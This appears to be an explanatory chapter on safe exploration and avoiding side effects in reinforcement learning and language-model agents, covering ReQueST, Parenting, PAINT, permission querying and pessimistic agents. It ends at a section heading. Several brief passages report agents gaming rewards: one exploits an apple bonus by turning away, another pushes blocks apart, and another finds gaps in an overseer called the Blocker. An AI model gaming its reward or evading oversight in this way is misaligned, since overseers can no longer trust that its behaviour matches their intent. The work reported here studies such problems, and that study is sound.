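The ReQueST agent was safer but ate one fewer apple. Rahtz and colleagues traced the lost performance mainly to the simulator, where apples flickered in and out of existence and long predictions sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. A programmed bonus for eating an apple also went wrong. It was triggered when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears, but the agent found that it could also trigger the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

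A second version of the arena contained two red blocks, and the distance between them determined the ordinary learner's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode, and it hardly ate any apples. Only ReQueST succeeded at the task. People had drawn low values wherever the agent came close to a block, so its agent had learned to keep away from the blocks before it could find out what pushing them would do.

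### Who fell off the edge

All the falls that Rahtz and colleagues count during ReQueST's training were contractors' mistakes. The researchers hadn't tried very hard to prevent them, and they expect that rewarding contractors for being careful would bring the number close to zero. For now, a 20-fold reduction from 900 falls would still leave 45.

The researchers also tested whether the agent could learn to avoid the edge without recordings of these mistakes. They removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained a new simulator, had people judge its clips, and fitted new reward models. The resulting agent was about as safe as the first. So a simulator trained without recordings of accidents can be enough, at least where the danger is visible in advance.

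The control doesn't make the exploration itself any safer, since removing a recording from the data doesn't undo the fall. Suppose people broke the vase only once in every 10,000 trips past it (an invented figure). The vase would have about a 22% chance of surviving 15,000 exploratory trips. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording people at tasks they are already doing, so that collecting the data causes no additional accidents. But the contractors had to wander because the simulator needs examples from everywhere, and people carrying laundry keep to the middle of the hall. A simulator trained on ordinary laundry trips would be poor in the places the robot should ask its owner about.

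The count also leaves out any harm done while choosing the reward model's settings. Ideally, one would test the finished agent in the simulator before deploying it, but the simulator wasn't accurate enough over a whole episode. The researchers therefore chose the settings by running agents in the arena itself and comparing their performance, which they note wouldn't be possible in a real-world application. In the hall, an agent could break the vase during any of these trial runs.

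### The porcelain cup

The agent has to approach the edge of the arena before it falls, and people can see the approach and mark it as bad. Rahtz and colleagues describe a case without any such warning, in which a robot grips a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe while the gripper is closed and almost certain to break once it opens, with hardly any state in between for a person to object to.

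The control experiment wouldn't apply to this case. If people demonstrate only safe handling, they open the gripper only when the cup is standing on a table. The simulator then has many examples in which the gripper opens and the cup stays where it is, and none in which the cup falls. It might well predict that a cup released in mid-air stays there. The person who watches this clip has to judge something that can't happen. If she labels what she sees, she may call it neutral, and the robot will learn that it may let go of the cup in mid-air.

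She could also object to every clip that shows the cup high above the floor. That would protect the cup, but the robot could no longer carry it across the kitchen.

Rahtz and colleagues propose two solutions. One is for people to drop plastic cups and hope that the simulator applies what it learned to porcelain. This seems promising because the simulator only has to predict the fall, not the shattering, since the person already knows what porcelain does on stone. But the reward model has to distinguish the two materials, or the robot will treat plastic cups as precious or porcelain cups as unbreakable.

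Alternatively, the agent may avoid the side effect by staying so close to the behaviour people approved of, carrying the cup with the gripper closed, that it never considers letting go. This fails when the danger is between the agent and its goal. In the arena with the red blocks, an agent that was only attracted to apples would have walked into the blocks, so it needed to learn that the blocks were bad.

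The vase in the hall is more like the edge than like the cup, because the basket has to come close to the vase before it can hit it. The owner can mark these nearly unsafe states as bad in a simulator whose training data includes no breakages. For the cup that the same robot takes out of the dishwasher, the owner needs the plastic substitute or a method other than ReQueST.

### What the simulator leaves out

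People can object only to what the simulator shows them. The contractors judged 50-step clips, less than a second of play, and the agent planned 100 steps ahead. Such a clip would end long before the cat escaped through an open front door. Longer clips would help only if the simulator included the cat and its predictions stayed accurate for that long.

A simulator that predicts camera images can't represent some side effects, such as noise that wakes the household or water seeping under the floorboards. The owner may still infer the noise from her own knowledge when she watches a clip of the robot dragging a basket over floor tiles at night. But then she has to foresee the side effect herself, and one reason to show her the consequences was to spare her that effort.

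An object can also be missing because the simulator has no information about it. When the red blocks were out of view at the start of an episode, the simulator generated blocks in arbitrary places. The researchers avoided this by always starting the agent facing the blocks. A robot that enters the hall backwards could plan a route around a vase that the simulator put in the wrong place and hit the real one.

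The contractors' instructions have a related weakness. They told contractors to draw a zero for any clip too blurry to make out, the same value as for a harmless view of a wall. This is sensible for apples, since the agent loses little by ignoring a smudge that might have been an apple. For side effects, it means the agent treats anything the simulator renders badly as harmless, and a simulator renders things badly when they were rare in its training data. For a household robot, it would be better to have people mark unclear clips as unsafe, although the robot would then avoid many harmless places.

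ReQueST also looks for errors only in its reward model, not in its dynamics model. When the reward model predicts too much reward for a trajectory, the person can see the behaviour and correct the label. If the dynamics model wrongly predicts that the basket will slip past the vase, the clip shows an intact vase, the person approves, and nobody finds out about the error until the robot tries it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of such risks, points out that an agent searching for the best plan can favour actions whose outcomes the simulator predicts too optimistically. The Road Runner agent found gaps in its Blocker in much the same way.

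### Simulated screens for language-model agents

Since 2025, much of the work on simulating actions before taking them has concerned language-model agents, which operate software by clicking, typing and calling other programs. Researchers in this field usually call the simulator a world model. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes it as a proxy between the agent and the real environment, which the agent can use to predict an action's effects with little effort and so avoid harmful or irreversible actions.

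Office software is a good example, because undo works only in some situations and one wrong click can damage a document that someone has worked on for weeks. Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, trained a simulator for Word, Excel and PowerPoint on recordings of agents using these programs. Given a screenshot and a proposed action, the simulator describes in words what will change and then draws the next screenshot. The agent proposes several actions, looks at the predicted result of each, and carries out one. For instance, an agent asked to protect a workbook with a password can compare the predicted screens for three different clicks.

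The simulated screenshots improved the results of all four language models in the test, but not by much. The scores measure how much of the tasks the agents completed:

| Language model | No simulation | Predicted screenshot | Screenshot and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0% | 41.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.6% | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 39.2% | 40.7% | 36.5% |

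Every agent did worse with both the description and the screenshot than with the screenshot alone, and two did worse than with no simulation at all. Guan and colleagues suspect that the description and the screenshot sometimes contradicted each other, or that their errors added up. The scores are also a poor measure of side effects, since an agent can complete a task and still ruin another sheet of the workbook.

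### Whether agents use a simulator well

A weak result like this could come from a flaw in the simulator or in the agent. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, separated the two by giving agents a perfect simulator, an exact copy of the environment where they could try any action before taking it for real. They tested nine language models with and without the copy on four kinds of interactive task, including games, navigation and robot manipulation.

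On average over the four tasks, six of the nine agents did worse with the copy, one did the same, and two improved by one or two percentage points. Many rarely used the copy. GPT-5 ran a simulation in 21% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7%. Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost every case, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When the researchers required all agents to simulate first, performance dropped further. The agents often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress.

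The FrozenLake task resembles the problem of the first mistake, since the agent has to cross a grid to a target without falling into a hole. With the simulator, GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 61% to 45%. So simulation can prevent irreversible errors, but only if the agent knows how to use it. All nine models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and newer agents may use a simulator better.

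Qian and colleagues also looked at what the agents asked the simulator, especially in a second set of tests with questions about pictures. Agents tended to settle on one guess and use the simulator to confirm it. If the guess was wrong, the simulator often produced a plausible picture that matched it. The researchers recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them. One of ReQueST's four searches goes further by deliberately looking for the worst outcome. An agent that simulates only the plan it already favours is unlikely to discover a side effect it has never thought of, however accurate the simulator is.

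### How far ahead the predictions hold

Outside such experiments, nobody has an exact copy of the environment. An agent can practise on a copy of a spreadsheet, but it can't copy the person who receives an email, so it has to rely on predictions.

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how well three language models predict what happens on a computer. Given a screen and an action, the models picked the right next screen out of two in 77 to 86% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. When they wrote out a plan for a whole task, only 50 to 65% of the plans agreed with the correct procedure for that software. With tutorials for the software, 85 to 95% did. The tutorials supplied facts about the particular program, much as the contractors' wanderings supplied facts about the arena.

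Small errors at each step add up quickly. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports the best results in highly structured text environments, where trained models predict about 99% of single steps correctly. If errors were independent, a 50-step prediction would be error-free only about 60% of the time. The survey also reports that simulations of realistic computer tasks with tutorials remain useful for up to three steps and get worse after that.

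Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter for side effects. Li and colleagues note that a predicted page may match the real one almost word for word and still lack the detail the decision depends on. They report that current language models often fail to predict hidden side effects that spread through a company's systems, where one change sets off others that the agent can't see. A simulator would be most valuable for these effects, because people have trouble foreseeing them too.

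*SafePred* (2026) targets such delayed harm. In its example, an agent deletes log files to tidy up. Nothing bad appears on the screen, but a later audit can no longer trace what happened. The system predicts the short-term and long-term risks of a proposed action, rejects actions that lead to high-risk states, and has the agent plan again. It bases these predictions on written safety policies, so it works best for harms the policy writers anticipated.

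### Nobody is watching the simulation

In ReQueST, a person judges the imagined behaviour, but in most of the newer systems no person sees it. Guan and colleagues' agent compares the predicted screens itself. In Mei and colleagues' system, a language model ranks the imagined outcomes by how well they serve the task, so an outcome that completes the task but annoys the owner can rank first.

Asking a person to judge every simulation would take too long. An agent that considers three actions at each of 20 steps produces 60 predicted screens, and at ten seconds each, judging them would take ten minutes per task. ReQueST avoids this by having people judge a few hundred clips once and fitting a reward model to their answers. The same method could work for office software, with people labelling predicted screens in which a file has disappeared or a message has gone to the whole company.

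A program that imitates the user would be even cheaper, but it may be too lenient. Li and colleagues describe a comparison of 31 simulated users with 451 real participants, in which many of the simulated users were excessively polite and forgiving. An agent that learned about side effects from them would receive too few objections.

Even an attentive person can miss a mistake if they judge only the screen predicted to follow an agent's action. After an agent sends an email to the wrong colleague, the next screen shows the inbox and a note that the message has gone out, just as it would if the address had been correct. The person will approve both emails, although the mistake is visible in the address line of the draft.

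## Judging recorded behaviour: the Parenting and PAINT experiments

A recording of the agent's work would show the person both the draft and the inbox. Nothing in it depends on a prediction, and she can watch it whenever she has time, but by then the wrong colleague has read the email. Similarly, a recording of the robot breaking the vase can save only other vases. A recording of another robot breaking a vase in another house could save the one in this hall. Recordings of people getting through the hall safely can also help, and they don't require an accident.

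Parenting and PAINT both combine recordings with requests for help. An agent trained with Parenting asks before it acts in unfamiliar surroundings, while one trained with PAINT asks after it gets stuck.

### Questions before acting, clips afterwards

In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) modelled their method loosely on how people raise children. The "parent" is the agent's human trainer, who must already understand the dangers. Frye and Feige tested the method in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of square cells where the agent moves one cell at a time.

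Before each step, the agent looks at the four neighbouring cells and counts how often it has asked for guidance in the same surroundings. If the count is f, it asks again with probability

p^f

where the designers choose p between 0 and 1. Since p⁰ = 1, the agent always asks in surroundings where it has never asked before, whether or not it suspects harm. With p = 0.5, the probability falls to 50% after one question and 25% after two. With p = 0.99, it is still about 90% after ten.

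The agent asks by proposing two different actions. The parent chooses one, accepts either, or rejects both, in which case the agent must propose another pair. The agent acts only after she answers.

At other times, the agent records short clips of its own behaviour, some showing the action it rates highest and others showing it trying something else. Later it finds two clips that begin in the same state and asks the parent which she prefers. Unlike the questions, the clips show things the agent has already done, so the robot has to hit the vase with the basket before its owner can compare that clip with one in which the basket avoids the vase.

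The agent learns from both kinds of answer by making the preferred action more probable than the other. It has no reward to maximise, so it gains nothing by evading the parent, unlike the Road Runner agent that found gaps in its Blocker. In one gridworld, agents could press a button to stop people from interrupting them. In 100 trials, no agent had learned to press it after 50 questions.

### About fifty questions either way

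The clearest test of the two kinds of question took place on an island, where an agent that stepped into the water drowned and had to start again. The agents began untrained, and a program that always answered correctly played the parent. Frye and Feige ran each method 1,000 times and counted what happened before the agent learned the best route:

| Method | Drownings | Questions before acting | Questions about clips |
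|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
| Clips only | 47 | none | 51 |
| Parenting with p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting with p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The agents that only showed clips and the most cautious agents both needed about fifty answers from the parent, but the clip-only agents drowned 47 times and the most cautious agents less than once on average. The most cautious agents also learned the best route without showing the parent any clips. So asking before acting prevents the first harm, while comparing clips can only improve later behaviour.

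With p = 0.5, agents still drowned because one question covers only two of the four actions. On the next visit, the agent has an even chance of acting without asking, and it may take an action that the parent has never seen. Even an average of 0.6 drownings per trial is a lot when the harm can't be undone, as when an agent breaks the only vase. If the drownings were spread randomly over the trials, about 45% of trials had at least one.

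### The box in the corner

Another gridworld represents irreparable side effects, such as breaking a vase. A box is in the agent's way, and if the agent takes the fastest route to the goal, it pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out. The agent can avoid this by taking a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable.

Frye and Feige use this example to explain why their agent learns a policy directly instead of learning a reward function from the parent's preferences. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for trapping the box and 0 otherwise. The fast route takes five steps and the safe one seven:

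| Reward function | Fast route, box trapped | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0 | 1 |
| The same, minus 1 for every step | −5 | −6 |

Under the second function, the agent would trap the box. But comparisons between clips of equal length can't distinguish the two functions, because subtracting 1 per step lowers both clips by the same amount. The designers would have to find the right version by trial and error for each new task, which could itself cause harm.

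"Parenting: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Input" argues that Parenting avoids negative side effects because a parent would never favour a clip of a very undesirable action. This is a good reason to expect the trained agent to leave the box alone, but it doesn't explain what prevents the first push, which depends on whether the agent asks the parent. The agent judges familiarity only by the four neighbouring cells, so a box just below the agent looks the same whether the box would slide onto open floor or into a corner. An agent that has often asked about boxes in the open may therefore push one into a corner without asking.

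In another experiment, agents practised with a parent in 0, 20 or 40 mazes that they could solve only by moving a box, and then had to learn ten new mazes. Agents with more practice needed to ask fewer questions in the new mazes, but the experiment did not count trapped boxes. Frye and Feige suggest that a manufacturer could train household robots this way in many homes, simulated and real, before selling them. Any vases broken in training would then belong to the manufacturer, and the customer would only have to teach the robot what is different about her house.

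### Longer clips and more independence

A step that looks wrong on its own may be the start of a safe detour, so Frye and Feige begin with one-step clips and lengthen them one step at a time. They call this maturation.

In a clip of T steps, the agent is learning only how to choose the first action. It takes the remaining steps with the policies it learned from shorter clips. If r₀ is the reward the parent has in mind for the first step and s₁ is the state that follows, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest

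r₀ + V_{T−1}(s₁)

V_{T−1} is the best value the agent can achieve in the remaining T − 1 steps if the parent's policy takes over afterwards. If the parent's answers are perfect and there are enough of them at every length, this amounts to value iteration, a standard planning procedure that converges on the optimal policy. The parent has to recognise a better result but doesn't have to understand the agent's strategy.

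The researchers tested this in a garden where plants dried out at random. The simulated parent always walked clockwise and watered about two plants in ten steps. After 1,000 questions at each clip length from one to four, the agent performed nearly as well as an ordinary reinforcement learner, which watered more than five.

### An agent that asks when it is stuck

A robot that practises by itself will sometimes get into a state it can't leave, for example by pushing a mug out of reach. Someone then has to notice and put the mug back. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, short for "proactive agent interventions", which trains the robot to notice these states so that people don't have to watch for them.

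They call a state reversible if the agent can still get back from it to where it started, so "irreversible" here always means irreversible by the agent. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent practises until a classifier estimates that its current state is more likely irreversible than reversible.
2. It requests help. Until help arrives, it can take random actions to collect more examples of being stuck.
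3. The person puts things right and labels the recording of everything since her last visit.
4. The classifier learns from all the labels so far. The agent learns to value irreversible states below anything else that could happen to it, and starts again.

In a simulated maze, the agent learned less efficiently without the random actions. The phase of random actions lasted 300 steps in two of the simulated tasks. In a kitchen, such a phase would be a bad idea, because a robot that had just knocked over a jug would start moving randomly among the broken pieces.

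### Labelling a recording with a few answers

Labelling every moment of a long recording would be tedious, but PAINT needs only a few answers. Suppose a recording has 15 frames and the mug goes out of reach in frame 11. The person doesn't know where to look, so the program starts in the middle:

| Frame shown | Can the robot still get the mug back? | What the answer settles |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | yes | Frames 1 to 8 are reversible |
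| 12 | no | Frames 12 to 15 are irreversible |
| 10 | yes | Frames 9 and 10 are reversible |
| 11 | no | Frame 11 is irreversible |

Four answers label all 15 frames. Each answer halves the stretch still in doubt, so a recording of T frames needs at most log₂(T + 1) answers, rounded up. That is at most 10 answers for 1,000 frames and 18 for 200,000.

This works because the labels can change only once. If the robot could still recover in frame 8, it could also recover in every earlier frame, since it got from there to frame 8 by itself. If it was stuck in frame 12, it stayed stuck until someone helped. The assumption fails if a passer-by puts the mug back halfway through the recording and nobody marks the frame.

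It also fails for most other kinds of disapproval. If a robot takes a dirty basket across a rug and then over the tiles, its owner objects to the frames that show it on the rug but not to those before or after. If she were asked only about a frame near the end, she would say everything was fine, and the program would wrongly approve the whole trip.

A wrong answer can also make many labels wrong. If the person mistakenly says "no" to frame 8, the program marks frames 8, 9 and 10 as irreversible too. In an appendix to *When to Ask for Help*, the researchers made a fifth of the labels wrong in parts of the maze. They also asked about neighbouring frames and took the majority answer. The agent succeeded 60% of the time when some trapped states were labelled reversible, and 80% when some states next to the traps were labelled irreversible.

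### What PAINT saves

The experiments used four simulated tasks, and a program supplied the labels:

| Task | Irreversible state | Labels | Requested resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a maze | In a trench | 3,260 | Resets came on a schedule |
| Put a mug in its place | Mug outside a boundary | 1,021 | 80 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | Peg off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
| Run at a given speed | Runner on its back | 8,748 | About 750 |

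Two earlier methods for safe reinforcement learning would have needed a label for each of the 200,000 states in the maze, and one of them needed three million labels for the running task. In the mug and peg tasks, PAINT asked for help about once every 25,000 steps, much less often than Leave No Trace, which asks whenever the agent fails to return to its starting state. MEDAL, which had no way of asking, got only ten scheduled resets and made no real progress.

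Xie and colleagues also compared PAINT with a method that needs no labels and instead learns from the order of events in recordings, on the principle that a change which rarely happens in reverse is probably irreversible. This method needed more resets than PAINT. Shaik and Venkataraman point out a weakness of such methods: an object lying still on the floor looks the same whether the recording runs forwards or backwards. *Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments* describes a later method that instead recognises irreversible states by how the agent behaves in them, and needs fewer manual resets than earlier methods.

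In the mug task, PAINT's agents started with 100 demonstrations and 1,000 generated examples of irreversible states. A classifier that has seen few such states may fail to recognise one, and Xie and colleagues warn that this can greatly delay the agent's next request for help.

### Stuck or broken

In PAINT, a reset always works, which is realistic for a mug out of reach. At ten steps a second (an invented rate), the mug task's roughly two million steps would take 56 hours. If each reset takes a minute, the person spends 80 minutes putting the mug back, plus time labelling, and doesn't have to watch the rest.

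Suppose the robot breaks the vase. If its description of the state includes the vase, the broken vase counts as irreversible, and PAINT works as intended. The robot notices that it can't get back to where it started and calls its owner. With ten answers from her, it finds the moment of the crash in a recording of 1,000 frames and learns to avoid such states. But the owner can't carry out the reset. If the description leaves out the vase, the robot isn't stuck, so it delivers the laundry and never calls her.

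Being stuck can also be harmless, as when a robot wedges itself under the sofa and someone has to pull it out. PAINT learns to recognise whether the robot can continue, which is a good guide to when it needs help but not to how much damage it has done. Xie and colleagues accept that an agent will inevitably enter some irreversible states while it explores, because it doesn't know in advance which ones they are. Their method makes the agent enter them less often and makes the results easier to repair.

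### Accidents recorded on purpose

If a recording has to contain an accident, people can choose one that does little harm. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) taught a real robot arm to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. They recorded 1,000 runs of random movement, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets on the table, and labelled the images that showed a spill.

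Those labels come too late to be useful by themselves, since the arm has to stop before anything falls out. The system therefore trains a dynamics model on the recordings and uses it to work out which earlier states make a spill unavoidable. It gives each state s the value

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max V(s′) }

Here ℓ(s) is negative if a spill is visible in s, and the maximum is taken over the states s′ that the robot can bring about next. V(s) is therefore negative if a spill has happened or if every available action leads to one. In a simulated task with blocks, the computed V(s) turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while a classifier detected the accident at step 28, when they had fallen.

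The filter switches to a safer policy when an action would lead to a state whose value is too low. The researchers tested this on a badly trained arm that often spilled about 85% of the bag. With the filter, the arm still spilled sweets in some of its 15 runs, but it lost 5% or more of the bag in only one.

Records of accidents don't cover every way of failing. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of Jenga, where a wooden tower can fall in far more ways than any dataset contains. In another example, a simulated car drove into a dangerous area that the training data didn't cover, and the dynamics model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The paper's safety filter treats very uncertain predictions as failures too.

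Recognising an accident in advance doesn't always make it avoidable. Shaik and Venkataraman trained a detector on labelled states in which an object was sliding towards the edge of a table. In one of the harder settings, it ranked a doomed state above a safe one about 98% of the time. The object still ended up out of reach in 95% of runs, and even a filter with perfect knowledge did no better, because the arm couldn't reach around the object to stop it.

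### Using failures the robot has already had

Robots fail often enough that nobody needs to stage failures, but *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, reports that researchers frequently discard recordings of these failures or label them only roughly. It recommends keeping the recordings and noting what led up to each failure. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) proposes that a robot should imitate only successes, and use recorded collisions to lower its estimate of how good similar situations are.

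A collision doesn't show what the robot should have done instead. In *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a program generates alternative actions for the moments around a failure, predicts their results with a dynamics model, and trains the robot on the best one. After two rounds of 20 recorded attempts per task, average success on seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81%. People gave no corrections, but they still reset the scene and labelled each attempt as a success or failure.

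The program did not reliably detect failures that were beyond repair. In 8 of the 37 failed attempts that the researchers examined, the scene had changed so much that the robot could no longer complete the task. The program should have rejected every correction from these attempts, but it used 18% of their frames for training. These made up only about 7% of all its corrections, which matters little for average success. In a household, however, some of the robot's training would teach it how to continue after something like a vase has broken.

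### Recordings without accidents

People can also record only safe behaviour and have the robot stay close to it. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) uses recordings of an expert to build an automatic emergency stop, which ends a training run as soon as the agent enters a state that the expert rarely or never visited. The aim was faster learning, but the same stop could protect a vase. If the owner always passes the vase at a distance, a robot heading towards it leaves the recorded area and triggers the stop before reaching it, as long as the robot has enough room to brake.

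Suppose a task has H steps, each worth at most 1, and the probabilities that the expert visits each forbidden state add up to ξ. Then the best policy that avoids those states earns at most ξH less reward than the expert. With ξ = 0.01, the loss is at most 1% of the highest possible reward. This assumes that the visiting probabilities are known. Estimating them from recordings adds an error, and the general guarantee requires about 15 million recordings to keep that error to five percentage points with 100 states. In the experiments, performance depended much less on the number of recordings than this guarantee suggests.

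However, the expert sets the standard, so the stop also rules out better routes she never took. If she moves the washing machine to the other end of the house, the robot will stop as soon as it turns towards the machine, until someone makes new recordings.

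## Leaving uncertain things untouched until a person permits a change

An emergency stop learned from recordings keeps the robot out of every place the owner never went, even where there is nothing to damage. A narrower restriction would let the robot go anywhere but forbid it to change anything without permission. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) worked out how a robot can plan under such a rule and which permissions it should ask for.

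They describe the world by features, such as whether the carpet is clean or where a box stands. Free features are those the robot knows it may change, including its own position. Locked features are those it knows it must never change, such as the condition of a vase the owner has warned it about. All others are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until the owner says otherwise. (Default permission settings in coding agents work on the same principle.)

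Unlike the rule of asking when disapproval seems likely, this default works even when the robot doesn't expect disapproval. A robot that sees nothing wrong with dirtying the carpet must still get the owner's permission first, so the owner can refuse before the carpet gets dirty.

To find its route, the robot solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The robot maximises its total reward, the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a), subject to

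x(s, a) = 0 for every state s in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value

The result is the best route that changes only what the robot is allowed to change. The rule is strict, since it also forbids the robot from moving a box out of the way and putting it back afterwards.

### Which permissions are worth asking for

A house contains far more unknown features than anyone wants to answer questions about, but most of them don't affect the task. In the paper's example, a robot has to cross an office to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a carpet. On other routes the robot has to open a door, and on some of those it also has to move one of two boxes. A third box and another door are never in the way, so no answer about them could change the robot's plan.

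The robot finds the relevant features by planning repeatedly. It first plans as if the owner had permitted everything, and notes that this plan dirties the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet locked, notes what the new plan changes, and continues until it finds no new features. The example has four relevant features, so there are 16 combinations of locked and free ones, but the robot can skip 11 of them because it already knows the best plan for each.

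If the owner will answer only a few questions, the robot also has to choose among the relevant features. Suppose it has a 20-step route that changes nothing unknown. Crossing a carpet would shorten the route to 8 steps, and moving a box would shorten it to 12. The owner will answer one question:

| What the owner would permit | Steps after asking about the carpet | Steps after asking about the box |
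|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 20 |
| The carpet only | 8 | 20 |
| The box only | 20 | 12 |
| Both | 8 | 12 |

A question's regret is the number of steps the robot would have saved by asking the other question. Asking about the carpet leads to regret only if the owner would permit the box alone, and the regret is then 20 − 12 = 8 steps. The regret from asking about the box is at most 20 − 8 = 12 steps, which happens if the owner would permit the carpet alone. The robot therefore asks about the carpet, because that question has the smaller maximum regret.

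In general, let u(q, C) be the value of the robot's best plan if it asks about the set of features q and the owner would permit changes to the set C. The robot can use only the permissions in both sets. The maximum regret of q is

MR(q) = max [u(q′, C) − u(q, C)]

where the maximum runs over all possible sets C and all alternative questions q′ of the same size. The robot asks the question with the lowest MR.

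In the example, a refusal leaves the robot with 20 steps whichever question it asks, so looking only at the worst outcome wouldn't settle the choice. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes (2012)* compares minimising the maximum regret with maximising the worst-case value, for agents that are unsure of their reward function. Minimising the maximum regret produced plans much closer to the best possible plan, though they took longer to compute.

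Maximum regret ignores how likely each answer is. If there is a 10% chance that the owner will permit a change to the carpet and a 90% chance for the box, asking about the carpet saves 1.2 steps on average and asking about the box saves 7.2. The robot would still ask about the carpet. A bad choice of question wastes time but doesn't endanger the carpet, since the robot changes nothing without permission. Zhang and colleagues point out that designers can therefore use rough approximations to choose questions without weakening the safety guarantee.

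### Ten carpets and one round of questions

The experiments used a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets in random places. The robot received no penalty for crossing a carpet and a random penalty between 0 and 1 for crossing any other cell, so it usually preferred the carpets. The left column and top row had no carpets, which guaranteed a safe route. Before moving, the robot could ask about a fixed number of carpets, all at once. The researchers ran 1,500 trials and scored each set of questions from 0, for the lowest possible maximum regret, to 1, for questions that gave the robot no useful information.

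Their algorithm always found the best set. A greedy method starts from the most promising plan and adds the features that plan changes. It did about as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but fell behind as that number grew. When the robot could ask about nearly all ten, even random questions did well. The algorithm's advantage was largest with four questions and ten relevant carpets.

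An example with a door shows how the greedy method can choose questions poorly. The owner may let the robot leave the door open, or let it through only if it closes the door again. The greedy method uses both its questions on the door to try to get the most generous answer. The best choice is to ask once about the door and then about the carpet, because closing the door takes only one extra step.

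These scores measure how good the questions were, not how much time the robot saved. They also can't measure safety, because the rule guarantees it as long as the owner answers correctly. An owner who mistakenly says yes about a box permanently allows the robot to move it, while a mistaken no only makes the robot take a longer route.

### When every route needs a permission

Sometimes the robot can't do its task without changing something it doesn't know it may change. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the robot asks the person one question after another until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the person that it can't reach the goal safely.

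A robot that never moves would satisfy the rule against unpermitted changes. The paper calls this behaviour "trivially safe" and excludes it by requiring that a safe plan also reach the goal.

The robot now needs an estimate of how likely the owner is to permit each change. Suppose both routes to the washing machine go through a closed door, and one then crosses a carpet while the other requires moving a box. The owner would permit opening the door with probability 0.5, and each of the other changes with probability 0.6. Asking about the door first is better than starting with the carpet, even though the owner is more likely to permit crossing the carpet, because refusing the door rules out both routes and the robot can stop asking. Starting with the door takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 for always choosing the route most likely to be permitted and asking about the change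 on it that the owner is most likely to permit.

The order changes if the owner will almost certainly permit the door (0.9) but probably not the carpet or the box (0.1 each). Then the robot should ask about the carpet and the box first, because the task is impossible if the owner refuses both. This order takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 when the robot starts with the door.

Computing the best order of questions exactly becomes slow as the number of features grows. With 14 carpets on a 6-by-6 grid, it took about 41 seconds per question. The researchers therefore tested two shortcuts that favour questions likely to make progress towards either a safe plan or a proof that none exists. Over 200 random layouts for each number of carpets, both shortcuts needed nearly as few questions as the best order and far less computing time. On a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets, where computing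 the best order was no longer feasible, the more elaborate shortcut came closest to the minimum number of questions.

If the probabilities are wrong, the robot asks more questions than it needs to, but it still changes nothing without permission.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

A list of features protects only what is on it, but *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs no list. The agent considers many models of the world, each of which predicts the results of its actions, and weights each model by its probability given everything the agent has seen. It then takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. With β = 0.95, the agent is "95% pessimistic".

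Suppose a robot has three models of the house (the figures are invented). Its fast route knocks over the vase, and its slow route goes around it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1:

| Model | Weight | Reward for the fast route | Reward for the slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the vase doesn't matter | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Breaking the vase ends all future reward | 0.16 | 0 | 0.7 |
| The slow route ends all future reward | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0 |

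If β is 0.75, the robot considers only the first model and takes the fast route. If β is 0.95, it considers the first two. The worst case is 0 for the fast route and 0.7 for the slow one, so the robot goes around the vase, although it thinks breaking the vase probably doesn't matter. If β is 0.99, it considers all three models. The worst case is 0 for both routes, so the robot lets a mentor choose the action.

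The agent also defers to the mentor when the mentor might do better. It draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and uses them to estimate the reward the mentor would get. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin. Without a mentor, such an agent would learn little, because its pessimism makes it reluctant to try anything new.

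### The guarantee and its price

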